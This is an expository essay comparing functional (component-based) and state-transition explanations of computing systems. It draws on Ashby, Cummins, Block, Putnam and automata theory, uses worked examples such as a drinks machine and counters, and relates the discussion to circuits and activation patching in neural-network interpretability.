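# Functional and state-transition explanations of computational systems

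## Two ways to explain a computing system

A computing system, such as a pocket calculator, lift controller, computer program or neural network, takes inputs and produces outputs according to some rule. People tend to explain how such a system works in one of two ways. A *functional explanation* divides the system into components, gives each a function, and shows how together they produce a capacity of the whole. A *state-transition explanation* lists the system's states and gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input.

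Engineers use both kinds of explanation. The documentation for a set of traffic lights may include a wiring diagram showing the timer, switches and lamps, and a chart of red, green and amber with arrows between them. But philosophers of psychology have argued over which kind a science of the mind should aim for. The question has also become practical in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, because researchers in that field publish explanations of both kinds.

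### States, inputs and transitions

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early writer on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), built up the state-transition form from simple examples. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starts with a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one, so that CAT becomes DBU. A table of 26 transitions defines the cipher completely. Such a table, he wrote, is "concerned with what happens, not with why it happens". A clock can be described in the same way. Its motion depends on the mainspring, the stiffness of the brass, the oil on the pivots and countless other factors, but the exact rule for the position of its hands is that each unit of time adds a fixed amount.

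*W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, an online summary of the book, defines a *state* as any well-defined condition that an observer could recognise if it occurred again. Most machines also respond to something outside them. One of Ashby's example machines has four states, a to d, and a lever with three positions. Each row below gives the next states for one position of the lever.

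| Lever | from a | from b | from c | from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d | d | b |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | d | c | d | b |

If the machine starts in c with the lever at 1, it moves to d and then to b. If the lever then shifts to 2, the machine moves to a and then back to b. The lever's position is the *input*. The table is the *transition function*, a rule q′ = δ(q, x) that gives the next state q′ from the current state q and the input x. A system with finitely many states, a set of inputs and a transition function is a *finite automaton*. If it also produces outputs, it needs another rule for them. A formula can often replace the table. For example, *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a paper on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, uses counters whose states and inputs are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. The next state is the current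 state plus the input, modulo n. With n = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so an input of 5 takes the counter from 10 to 3.

A state-transition explanation depends on a substantive choice about which variables make up the state, and finding the right ones can take work. Ashby imagined a scientist who pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30° to one side, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°. As a check, the scientist then releases the pendulum from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Because 10° is followed by −24° in the first run and by 3° in the second, no transition function exists for angles alone. If the state includes angular velocity as well as angle, each state has exactly one successor.

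### Components and functions

A *component* is a part that one can pick out and, at least in principle, remove or swap: a gear, a relay, a group of units in a neural network. *Function* is harder to define. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, yet most people would call only the pumping its function. The philosopher Robert Cummins traced the difference to what people are trying to explain. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that a thing has a function only relative to an account of some capacity of the system that contains it. The function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of how s manages to ψ, if x can φ in s and A explains how s manages to ψ partly by appeal to that ability. For example, pumping is the heart's function relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports oxygen, food and waste, because that analysis appeals to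 the heart's ability to pump.

Someone could try to explain the noise of the circulatory system, and then thumping would count as a function. Cummins considered this case and treated it as a matter of degree. An analysis is more useful when the simpler capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, so that a complex organisation has to account for the difference. Explaining a large noise in terms of smaller noises does poorly by that standard.

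*Functional analysis* is Cummins's term for breaking a capacity into simpler capacities organised as in a program or flow chart. On an assembly line, each simpler capacity belongs to a separate station, so analysing the capacity also divides the line into parts. Cummins's later essay *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* points out that this is common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to find and repair. But functional analysis doesn't require each simpler capacity to belong to a separate part. For example, someone who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, which breaks baking into steps such as measuring and stirring, but the whole cook does the stirring, not an organ dedicated to it.

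His other example is arithmetic. To multiply 27 by 32 on paper, a person works out 2 × 7 and the other single-digit products, gets the rows 54 and 810, and adds them column by column, including 5 + 1 in the tens column. The person has the capacity to do each step, but as far as anyone knows, no component of the person has the capacity to do 2 × 7. Cummins concluded that functional analysis "puts very indirect constraints on componential analysis". The analysis must still end in capacities that the make-up of the actual system explains. Otherwise, he argued, there is no reason to think that this system exercises the capacity in this way. Functional analysis therefore leaves open whether the simpler capacities belong to identifiable parts, while a functional explanation claims that they do.

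Cummins (1983), in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, set all this inside a broader division of scientific theories into transition theories and property theories. The philosopher Terry Smith quotes the central definitions in *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* (1988). *Transition theories* "explain changes of state in a system as effects of previous causes". *Property theories* explain what gives a system S a property P, by showing that anything with certain components, organised in a certain way, is bound to have it. Smith illustrates transition theories with an example from behaviourist psychology. If an animal can choose between two sources of reward, one that delivers on average every 30 seconds and another that delivers every 15, its responses will tend to divide between them in the ratio of 1 to 2. Smith argued that such a law can hold and be worth having even if nobody knows the mechanism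 behind it.

State-transition explanations correspond only roughly to transition theories, and functional explanations only roughly to property theories. Ashby's tables deliberately leave out causes, whereas a transition theory is about causes. Cummins also thought a machine table could explain in the way a property theory does. In his view, someone who has the table of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions) can use it to explain everything the machine is capable of, such as multiplying, but may be unable to predict what the machine will do next because they don't know its initial state. But he strongly criticised explanations that only restate the facts in general terms, like that of the doctor in Molière who says opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. It is debatable whether this criticism also applies to a state table, and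 philosophers dispute how much a machine table has to do with function.

### Three multipliers

Cummins used a pair of imaginary machines to show how one capacity can have two analyses. Both multiply. M1 uses the method of partial products that children learn at school: multiply N by each digit of the multiplier, shift, and add up the rows. M2 adds N to a running total over and over. For 12 × N it performs twelve additions and for 24 × N it performs twenty-four, so 24 × N takes it twice as long. M1 shows no such pattern. Since 12 and 24 both have two digits, it needs about the same time for each, and its time goes up in a step when the multiplier gains a digit. (The printed essay has "M1" in a couple of places where the argument requires M2, the repeated adder.)

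M2's timing is a side effect of how it multiplies. It is good evidence about which machine is being observed, though nobody would build a theory of multiplication to explain it. Cummins thought such evidence matters a great deal in psychology, because one can always in principle construct a rival model that has the same capacity and gives the same answers. Such models are *weakly equivalent*. He cited an extreme case from Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata, who showed in 1992 that for any parser written in a certain symbolic programming language, one can construct a neural network that produces the same parses.

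M3 undermines the evidence from response times. It computes the product, computes how long a repeated adder would have taken, and times its answer to match. M3 may be very hard to distinguish from M2 from the outside, though Cummins listed some ways to do it. An experimenter might disable the timing routine and find that M3 can still multiply. Very large multipliers might also reveal the difference, because working out the delay takes time too, and that time need not grow in proportion to the multiplier. Or the delay might be "cognitively penetrable", the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's term for processes that vary with what the subject believes or wants, in which case it could hardly be a mere by-product. Psychologists have had the same argument about mental images. People resemble M2 if their response times in mental rotation tasks come from turning a picture-like representation in the head,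 and M3 if they are estimating how long a real object would take to turn.

### Same outputs, same transitions, same response to tampering

Whether the three multiplying systems do "the same thing" depends on the comparison. Two systems have *input-output equivalence*, also called weak equivalence, if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of their internal processes. M1, M2 and M3 are all equivalent in this sense if only the product counts as output. If the time taken to answer also counts, M1 no longer matches the other two, but M2 and M3 still match each other, at least for multiplier values where M3's timing matches M2's. So even this weak comparison requires agreement on what counts as output.

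A stricter comparison is sameness of *transition structure*. Ashby gives two small machines, each with four states and two inputs, that look unrelated.

| Machine and input | Next state from each state |
|---|---|
| Machine P, input 1 | a→a, b→c, c→d, d→c |
| Machine P, input 2 | a→b, b→a, c→d, d→c |
| Machine Q, input 3 | g→k, h→j, j→h, k→g |
| Machine Q, input 4 | g→k, h→h, j→g, k→g |

Renaming h, j, g and k as a, b, c and d, input 4 as 1, and input 3 as 2 turns Q's table into P's. Ashby calls machines that match under such a one-to-one renaming *isomorphic*. M1 and M2 are not isomorphic. To compute 12 × N, M2 passes through twelve running totals, while M1 computes 2N and 10N and adds them, and no renaming of the states turns one series into the other. This result depends on how finely one divides the process. If the only states are "question received" and "answer given", M1 and M2 no longer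 differ.

Two explanations can also agree or disagree about what would happen if someone changed an internal part. Suppose a current should pass only when two relays, X and Y, are both on. An electrician can put a switch for X and a switch for Y in series on a single wire, or can connect two such wires in parallel. The state table is the same either way. (Ashby cites Claude Shannon's result that any given behaviour can be produced by indefinitely many relay networks.) But if one wire is cut, the single-wire version stops passing current and the two-wire version still works. An explanation by parts has to be correct about this difference, which the state table does not show. The theory of causal abstraction formalises the comparison of explanations under such changes as a relation between a simple model and the network it describes.

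These cases depend on *multiple realisability*, the possibility that systems built differently satisfy the same description. A *realisation* is a concrete system whose states or parts one can match to those of the description. In one example, Ashby compares a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dragging in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the values suitably adjusted, the wheel's dial and the circuit's meter give identical readings for any sequence of inputs. If the middle of each system is covered, no number of tests will tell them apart. Ashby concluded that experiments on a machine's inputs and outputs can identify it only up to isomorphism.

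Functions can also be realised in many ways. For example, surgeons have replaced hearts with artificial pumps. Cummins suggested that this should be true of computing systems in particular because the more an explanation relies on a system's organisation, the less the physical details matter. A person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, but a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds do not have substantially the same explanation. A state table does not specify which parts carry out the transitions, and a functional explanation does not specify what each part is made of.

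*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides a controlled case in neural networks. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for it: four sort the list and check the result, and two count in order to catch duplicates. They coded each procedure into a transformer by hand and generated a hundred variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All six hundred networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers revealed little about which procedure each one used. Their internal activations revealed more. Sun and Toneva scored similarity from 0 to 1, where a high score means that two networks resemble each other about as closely as each resembles other variants of its own procedure. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another and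 0.01 with the counting networks. Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each network contained because they had coded it in, but researchers don't start with that knowledge when a network has learned its task from data.

### Circuits, probes and activation patching

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. The computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A *circuit* is a subset of those components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. In a small transformer, two attention heads (components that move information between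 positions in a text) produce this continuation. The earlier head copies information about each symbol to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. The later head, working from the final B, finds the position with this copied information and makes the model more likely to predict C. This is a functional explanation in the full sense because it identifies two parts, describes what each does, and shows how they produce a capacity together. Few circuits explain a behaviour this neatly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

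A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the grammatical role of a word, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*; language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. The information also doesn't have to come from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with hidden states, and found that a simple probe could recover from the activations what an ideal observer would believe about those states. The same kind of probe did about as well on untrained transformers.

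*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses particular components to produce its output. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Let M be a score for how strongly the model prefers that answer, f(x) its normal output, and S the components under test. The effect of S is M(f(x)) minus M of the output after the patch. A large difference means that S mattered, but does not show what S was doing. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, whereas permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit.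 Sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect can overstate what the region itself contributes. In language models, later components can partly make up for an attention head that an experimenter has removed, so the measured effect can understate the head's contribution.

Patching can also test a state-transition explanation. If two moments in a computation belong to the same state, replacing the activations at one with those at the other should hardly affect the output, and a swap between different states should affect it more. X uses this as one check on whether a transformer has the states an analyst has assigned to it.

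Circuits dominate current work, but Barez and colleagues point out in their survey that a network's mechanism can also be modelled as a finite automaton. In the 1990s Giles, Omlin and others sorted the internal activations of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, into separate states, and described the networks' decisions as transitions between them. Hu and colleagues likewise place circuits alongside trajectories through a state space, and consider the approaches compatible. Even if they are compatible, a circuit and a state table for one network might be the same explanation in two notations, or they might lead to different predictions once somebody alters a part. Each also fits many systems besides the one it came from, and perhaps not the same ones. When do the two explanations agree, how does multiple realisability affect each, and when can a researcher restate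 a result from one form in the other?

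## A drinks machine: state tables and functional roles

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block gives the state table for a vending machine simple enough to explain completely in both ways. The machine accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents), sells Coke, and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
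| Dime | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

If the machine starts in S1 and a customer inserts a nickel, nothing comes out and the machine goes into S2. A dime then produces a Coke and a nickel, and the machine returns to S1. Block doesn't give the price, but the table implies that a Coke costs 10 cents, since a dime in S1 buys a Coke and leaves the machine in S1. The other three cells fit that price if S2 means the customer has 5 cents of credit.

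The table also defines its own states. Block's encyclopedia entry *What is functionalism?* (1996) writes out such a definition for a machine that detects whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. For the drinks machine, it would go like this. Something is in S1 if there are two properties P and Q such that:

- with P, a nickel produces no output and a change to Q, while a dime produces a Coke and no change;
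- with Q, a nickel produces a Coke and a change to P, while a dime produces a Coke, a nickel and a change to P;
- the thing has P.

The definition mentions coins and drinks, but it specifies P and Q only by how they relate to coins, drinks and each other. They could be positions of a lever or voltages in a chip. Block wrote that the two states "can have virtually any natures", provided those natures produce these connections. The connections must also hold for coins that nobody inserts. A box that has received nothing but dimes realises the table only if a nickel would have put it into S2.

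### From the parts to the table, and back

A functional explanation of the same machine could list five components.

- The coin sensor identifies each coin and passes on its value v, which is 5 or 10.
- The running total holds the customer's credit r, which starts at 0, and adds v to it.
- The comparison unit checks whether r + v has reached the price of 10.
- The dispenser releases a Coke if it has.
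- The change-giver then returns r + v − 10 cents and sets the total back to 0.

If r + v is below 10, the running total keeps it until the next coin. Working through the possible cases gives four rows.

| Credit r | Coin v | r + v | Enough? | Output | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | No | None | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes | A Coke | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes | A Coke | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes | A Coke and a nickel | 0 |

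Between coins the credit is always 0 or 5. If we call these states S1 and S2, the four rows are the four cells of Block's table. So anyone can work out the state table from this functional explanation, without knowing whether a toothed wheel or a memory chip stores the running total.

You can't work backwards from the state table to the functional roles of a machine's parts. A machine with no electronics could have exactly the same table. In this machine, coins roll down tracks past a hinged flap. When the flap points left, a nickel rolls into the cash box and knocks the flap to the right, while a dime takes a different track and trips the Coke release. When the flap points right, either coin trips the release and knocks the flap back to the left, and the dime also trips a catch that lets one nickel fall into the change tray. The machine has four tracks, one for each cell of the table, and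 it doesn't add anything or compare anything with a price.

The flap resembles a running total in that it points right exactly when the customer has 5 cents of credit, so an engineer could read the credit off it. But the running total in the five-part explanation also does the adding, and no part of the flap machine has that job. This difference matters when somebody alters the machine. If the owner raises the price to 15 cents, the five-part machine needs only one number changed, in the comparison unit and the change-giver, and it then has three states, with credits of 0, 5 and 10 cents. The flap machine needs a third flap position and new tracks. If gum blocks the track that a dime takes when the flap points left, a customer who inserts only a dime gets nothing, but two nickels still buy a Coke. Removing any one part from the five-part machine would never produce exactly that fault.

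Customers can't even tell how many states the machine has. An engineer could build one with two idle states that respond to coins in the same way, one entered after a sale that ends with a nickel and the other after a sale that ends with a dime. Malicki (2022) proved in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States* that every Turing machine has a behaviourally equivalent counterpart whose internal states can all be told apart by behaviour. An observer therefore never has to assume surplus states to account for a machine's behaviour, but the machine may still have them.

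### Putnam's machine tables

"Functional" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) distinguishes the familiar kind of explanation, by parts, from the theory that mental states are "functional states". When Hilary Putnam proposed this theory in the 1960s, he defined a functional state by a table like the one for the drinks machine, so "functional" implied nothing about parts.

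Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* traces how Putnam came to equate mental states with machine states. In 1960 Putnam only drew an analogy between them, saying that both seem to get their identity from their relations to inputs, outputs and other states. He did not equate them because the mind might not be a causally closed system. By 1967 he was willing to, and his *The nature of mental states*, written that year and reprinted in 1975, proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism.

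His model was a *probabilistic automaton*, whose table gives the probability of each next state and each output instead of a single result. He called a true statement that a system has states related in the way some table specifies a *Description* of the system, and the state it is in at a given moment its *Total State*. The hypothesis about pain then has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
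2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it receives one of them.

Putnam admitted that clause 1 is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, an idea he later developed into a theorem about rocks. Clause 3 is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. Putnam had to add this condition on parts separately because a table for the whole swarm would not show that the swarm consists of bees.

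Putnam argued against identifying pain with a brain state on the grounds of multiple realisability, although he didn't use the term. The brain-state theorist needs a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought this possible, since octopuses and mammals have evolved eyes with nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theorist also needs such a state for hunger and every other psychological state. A single failure would refute the theory, and Putnam considered one overwhelmingly probable. He thought a shared state table more likely, because people already identify states such as thirst by how they lead to other states and to behaviour. An animal that never drank and never seemed satisfied by water wouldn't count as thirsty.

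That last consideration makes the comparison a little unfair. If people pick out thirst partly by its transitions, any two species that get thirsty will share some transitions, which is no evidence that their full tables match. Putnam also had no data on octopus hunger. Later critics have also attacked the factual premise. Polger and Shapiro's *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* recounts that David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim suggested early on that human pain, as opposed to pain in general, might simply be a human brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists could hardly use animal brains as models of human ones if the two were as different as the argument requires.

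Putnam's conclusion requires more than a difference in materials. Block's example is temperature. Wood, metal and glass differ in microscopic structure, but they can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Putnam must also assume that there is no such shared physical property. This is plausible for the drinks machine, since it is hard to think of a physical property that a flap pointing left shares with a memory chip storing zero, and that is absent from everything that isn't in S1.

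Even then, the argument doesn't favour states over parts, because functions are multiply realisable too. If it shows that S1 is not a kind of physical state, it also shows that a running total is not a kind of physical object.

### Block and Fodor's objections

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, accepted Putnam's criticism of the brain-state theory but doubted that machine tables were the right replacement. They gave six arguments against the claim that each organism has a unique best description as a probabilistic automaton, and that each of its psychological states is one of the states in that description. One argument concerns how pain feels, and another the difference between having a belief and undergoing an experience. The other four also bear on how much a state table can explain.

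#### One state at a time

An automaton is in only one table state at a time. A person can have a toothache while thinking about lunch, and both may affect what the person does next. A table can represent one state leading to another but, as Block and Fodor pointed out, not two mental states acting together. They suggested that a set of automata running in parallel and communicating with each other would be a better model.

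Suppose the drinks machine also has a stock sensor, which registers whether any Coke is left. The machine can now have 5 cents of credit and be out of stock at the same time. A single table can still describe it with four states, one for each combination of credit and stock. Ten such two-way components would need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. But if the four states are called T1 to T4, their names don't show that two of them involve the same credit. Block and Fodor knew that an algorithm can turn any set of parallel automata into one equivalent automaton, but they argued that the two descriptions cannot both be the best one.

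This is a good argument against identifying a toothache with a total state. It has less force against state-transition explanations in general, because a state can consist of several variables, like the pendulum's angle and velocity. But such an explanation divides the system's state into pieces, which raises the question of whether separate parts of the system hold them. Putnam's own account of pain is also less vulnerable to the argument than the theory that Block and Fodor attacked. His fourth clause ties pain to a set of inputs, so an organism could be in pain in many different Total States. The clause doesn't help with beliefs, which have no characteristic input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) reports that most later functionalists gave up machine tables because a table's states are total states, and defined mental states through a whole psychological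 theory instead.

#### A list without structure

A machine table lists the machine's states, but Block and Fodor argued that a person's possible beliefs do not form a finite list, because someone can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on without end. Beliefs also resemble one another in systematic ways. Believing that P is in some sense a constituent of believing that P and Q, but "is a constituent of" has no meaning for machine states such as S1 and S2. Sentences raise the same problem, and linguists solve it by describing sentences as products of a fixed vocabulary and set of rules. Block and Fodor thought psychology would have to do the same for beliefs.

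The part about infinity depends on ignoring the limits of memory and lifespan, as they acknowledged, but the part about structure doesn't, and it already applies to a slightly more expensive drink. At a price of 50 cents, the credit between coins can be any multiple of 5 cents from 0 to 45, so the table has ten states. Somebody who studied the table would notice that each nickel moves the machine one step along a chain. But a list of ten state names leaves out the explanation for the chain, which is that the states are amounts of money and each coin adds to the amount.

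A rule can supply it. If the price is p, the new credit is r + v when that is less than p, and 0 otherwise. This is still a state-transition explanation, since it gives the next state for every state and input, but its states are numbers and it uses arithmetic to relate them. So the objection succeeds against bare lists but not against transition rules over structured states. Block and Fodor allowed for something similar by distinguishing the states listed in a table from an automaton's *computational states*, which include anything definable from its inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just completed a proof. Their arguments leave open the possibility that psychological states correspond to computational states.

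The rule also doesn't determine what is inside the machine. A 50-cent flap machine with ten positions follows it too, although no part of that machine adds.

#### Damn and darn

Two table states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states. Suppose two people differ only in that one tends to say "damn" after stubbing a toe and the other "darn". Block and Fodor observed that, by this standard, they have different kinds of pain. Any state that leads to the pain then has a different next state in each person, so it differs too, as does any state that leads to that one. If each state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that differ in any state have no states in common.

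Drinks machine B is like machine A except that it keeps the change, so a dime in S2 produces only a Coke. The other three cells of their state tables look identical. But A's S2 and B's S2 differ in output, so they are different states. A nickel in S1 leads to these different states, so A's S1 and B's S1 are different too, and the two machines have no states in common.

According to the functional explanation, B is A without a working change-giver. The coin sensor, running total, comparison unit and dispenser are the same in both. This is how a repairer would see it, and it shows an advantage of explaining by parts. But the advantage depends on describing each part's job locally. If the running total's function were defined by its contribution to everything the machine does, selling Coke *with correct change* would be a different capacity from selling it without, and the functions of the parts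 would differ between A and B, just as the states do.

A defender of tables can reply in two ways. One is to use coarser outputs, counting both words as "swears", but then something other than the table must determine which differences to ignore. Block notes that the difference between the two words can sometimes be mentally significant. The other is to replace strict identity with degrees of similarity between tables. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain and predict, since a person can learn from a machine's table without sharing its exact states. But it doesn't defend the theory that Block and Fodor attacked, which required an exact criterion for when two creatures are in the same mental state.

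### Are both explanations sketches?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, with some of the structure left out. Filling in the gaps turns a sketch into a full *mechanistic explanation*, which accounts for a phenomenon by describing a system's physical parts, what they do and how they fit together. Piccinini and Craver use "functional analysis" more broadly than Cummins did. They distinguish three kinds, all of which they consider incomplete: analysing a system by its internal states, breaking a task into subtasks, and drawing diagrams of connected boxes. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, concludes that psychology describes aspects of the same mechanisms as neuroscience and is not an independent kind of explanation.

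Both explanations of the drinks machine are incomplete in this sense. But "sketch" suggests an outline of one particular mechanism, and the table fits the adding machine and the flap machine equally well. The five-part explanation excludes the flap machine, so it limits how the gaps can be filled. How much the omissions matter also depends on the question. The table is enough for a customer who wants to know what happens after a nickel and a dime, but someone repairing a machine that has stopped giving change needs to know about its parts.

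The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf rejects the proposal for psychology. In *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020), he points out that psychological and neuroscientific models come from different theoretical frameworks, have different basic concepts, are constrained by different experimental results, and are tested by different methods, so it is unclear that one kind is an unfinished version of the other. A related blog post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, raises the question of how far the two can differ about causal structure before someone has to reconcile them. In a drinks machine, for example, the credit might depend on the joint position of several levers, each of which also helps to sort coins. A model with a separate running total could predict every sale, although an engineer would find no such total inside. Piccinini and Craver could reply that this makes the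 model a bad sketch. Weiskopf's position is more attractive if the model also correctly predicts what happens when the price changes, because it has captured something about how the machine works that a list of levers might obscure.

Lawrence Shapiro disagrees about multiple realisation itself. Piccinini's theory of computation includes the claim that computing systems are multiply realisable. Polger and Shapiro dispute the step from "the mind computes" to "the mind is multiply realised". They argue that a process can easily be described as a computation, since even digestion takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output. Even if mental states really are computational, further evidence is needed to show that different physical processes realise them. They think the sciences can remain separate for reasons that don't depend on multiple realisation, so a mechanist who refuted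 the argument from multiple realisability would not have shown that psychology is part of neuroscience.

In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) takes a position between the two sides. She defends Piccinini and Craver against several objections, but argues that functional analysis also refers to the structure of a task. If what a task is doesn't depend on any mechanism, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation after all. For example, the machine that keeps the change might be broken, or its owner might have decided to keep people's nickels. Its complete blueprint could be identical in either case, and whether it is faulty depends on the task it was supposed to perform.

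### How finely to specify the function

Much of this debate assumes that it is clear when two systems do the same thing in different ways. In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski doubts this assumption and tests it on two IBM computers. The 709 used vacuum tubes and its successor, the 7090, used transistors. The 7090 was half the size, consumed 70% less power and ran about six times faster. The two machines look like a textbook case of multiple realisation because they had the same logical diagram and could run the same programs despite these physical differences.

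Miłkowski lists five ways to specify what such a computer does: by the full formal model of its computation, by the mathematical function it computes, by the series of simpler functions it goes through, by its connections to printers and other devices, or by its physical implementation, including speed and patterns of breakdown. The IBM 709 and 7090 do the same thing under the first four specifications but different things under the last, so under that one they are not two realisations of one function. But he argues that a specification that ignores differences in speed should also ignore comparable differences in hardware, and at that level of detail tubes and transistors count as the same kind of part, just as a corkscrew with five turns in its screw is not a new realisation of the corkscrew with four. The two machines look like a case of multiple realisation only if their functions are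 described coarsely and their hardware finely.

He does accept some cases as genuine, such as an Intel computer running software that imitates a PowerPC computer, because the two are organised differently. For pairs like the 709 and 7090, he prefers David Chalmers's term *organisational invariance*. A property is organisationally invariant if it is kept through any change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts.

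Consider three drinks machines: one that adds with gears, one that adds electronically, and the flap machine.

| What has to match | Gear adder and electronic adder | Electronic adder and flap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output for every series of coins | Same | Same |
| Transitions between S1 and S2 | Same | Same |
| Steps of adding and comparing | Same | Different |
| Steps, speed and typical faults | Different | Different |

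By Miłkowski's standard, the two adders, like the two IBMs, are not a case of multiple realisation, because they share an organisation and differ in material. The five-part functional explanation is organisationally invariant between them, but it does not fit the flap machine, whose parts are organised differently. The flap machine still satisfies the same two-state table, so the table is a much better candidate for multiple realisation.

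That result depends on the level of detail in each description. A coarser functional explanation, with one part that takes coins and another that hands over drinks, would be true of all three machines. A finer state table could include a state in which an adder has computed r + v but has not yet compared it with the price. The gear adder and the electronic adder both pass through that state between S1 and S2, but the flap machine doesn't, so the finer table would distinguish the two adders from the flap machine without mentioning any parts.

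## A counter: how far a state table determines the parts

A reader can work out the drinks machine's state table from its five parts, but cannot work out the parts from the table. Automata theory, the mathematical study of machines with discrete states, describes both inferences more exactly. Counters are convenient examples because their tables are regular. The counters in the first section could add any number modulo n, but here a *counter modulo n* has only one input, a pulse, which moves it from each state to the next, and from n − 1 back to 0.

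### From parts to a table

Suppose that two components receive the same inputs and don't affect each other. If one is in state p and the other in state r, the whole system is in the joint state (p, r), and its transition function is

δ((p, r), x) = (δ₁(p, x), δ₂(r, x)).

This is the *product construction*, which *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata* (Gaži and Rovan, 2007) calls the parallel connection of two automata. The number of joint states is the product of the components' numbers of states, so a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3 have six joint states. Starting from (0, 0), successive pulses take the pair through (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and back to (0, 0).

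A system may never reach some of its joint states. A counter modulo 4 and a counter modulo 6 have 24 joint states, but if both start at 0, they are both back at 0 after 12 pulses, so they only ever reach 12 of them. They can't reach (0, 1), for example, because the number of pulses would have to be even for the first counter to be at 0 and odd for the second to be at 1.

If the components affect each other, the next state of each may also depend on the current states of the others. The joint table takes longer to work out, but each combination of joint state and input still has one successor. This is true even if the connections are circular, provided that each component responds to the states the others were in just before the pulse.

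### From behaviour to the smallest table

An experimenter may have only a sealed box with inputs and outputs, without access to its parts or its state table. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this situation in 1956. Two states are *indistinguishable* if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging such states gives a smaller machine that behaves identically.

Suppose a ratchet wheel has six positions, each pulse turns it by one position, and a lamp is on in positions 0 and 3.

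| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | On | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Next position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

We can find the indistinguishable positions by grouping them by output, which gives {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, and then checking where a pulse takes the members of each group. Positions 0 and 3 go to 1 and 4, which are in the same group, so they stay together. But 1 and 4 go to positions where the lamp is off, while 2 and 5 go to positions where it is on, so the second group splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Another round of checks produces no more splits. The six positions reduce to three states, which form a counter modulo 3 with the lamp on in one state.

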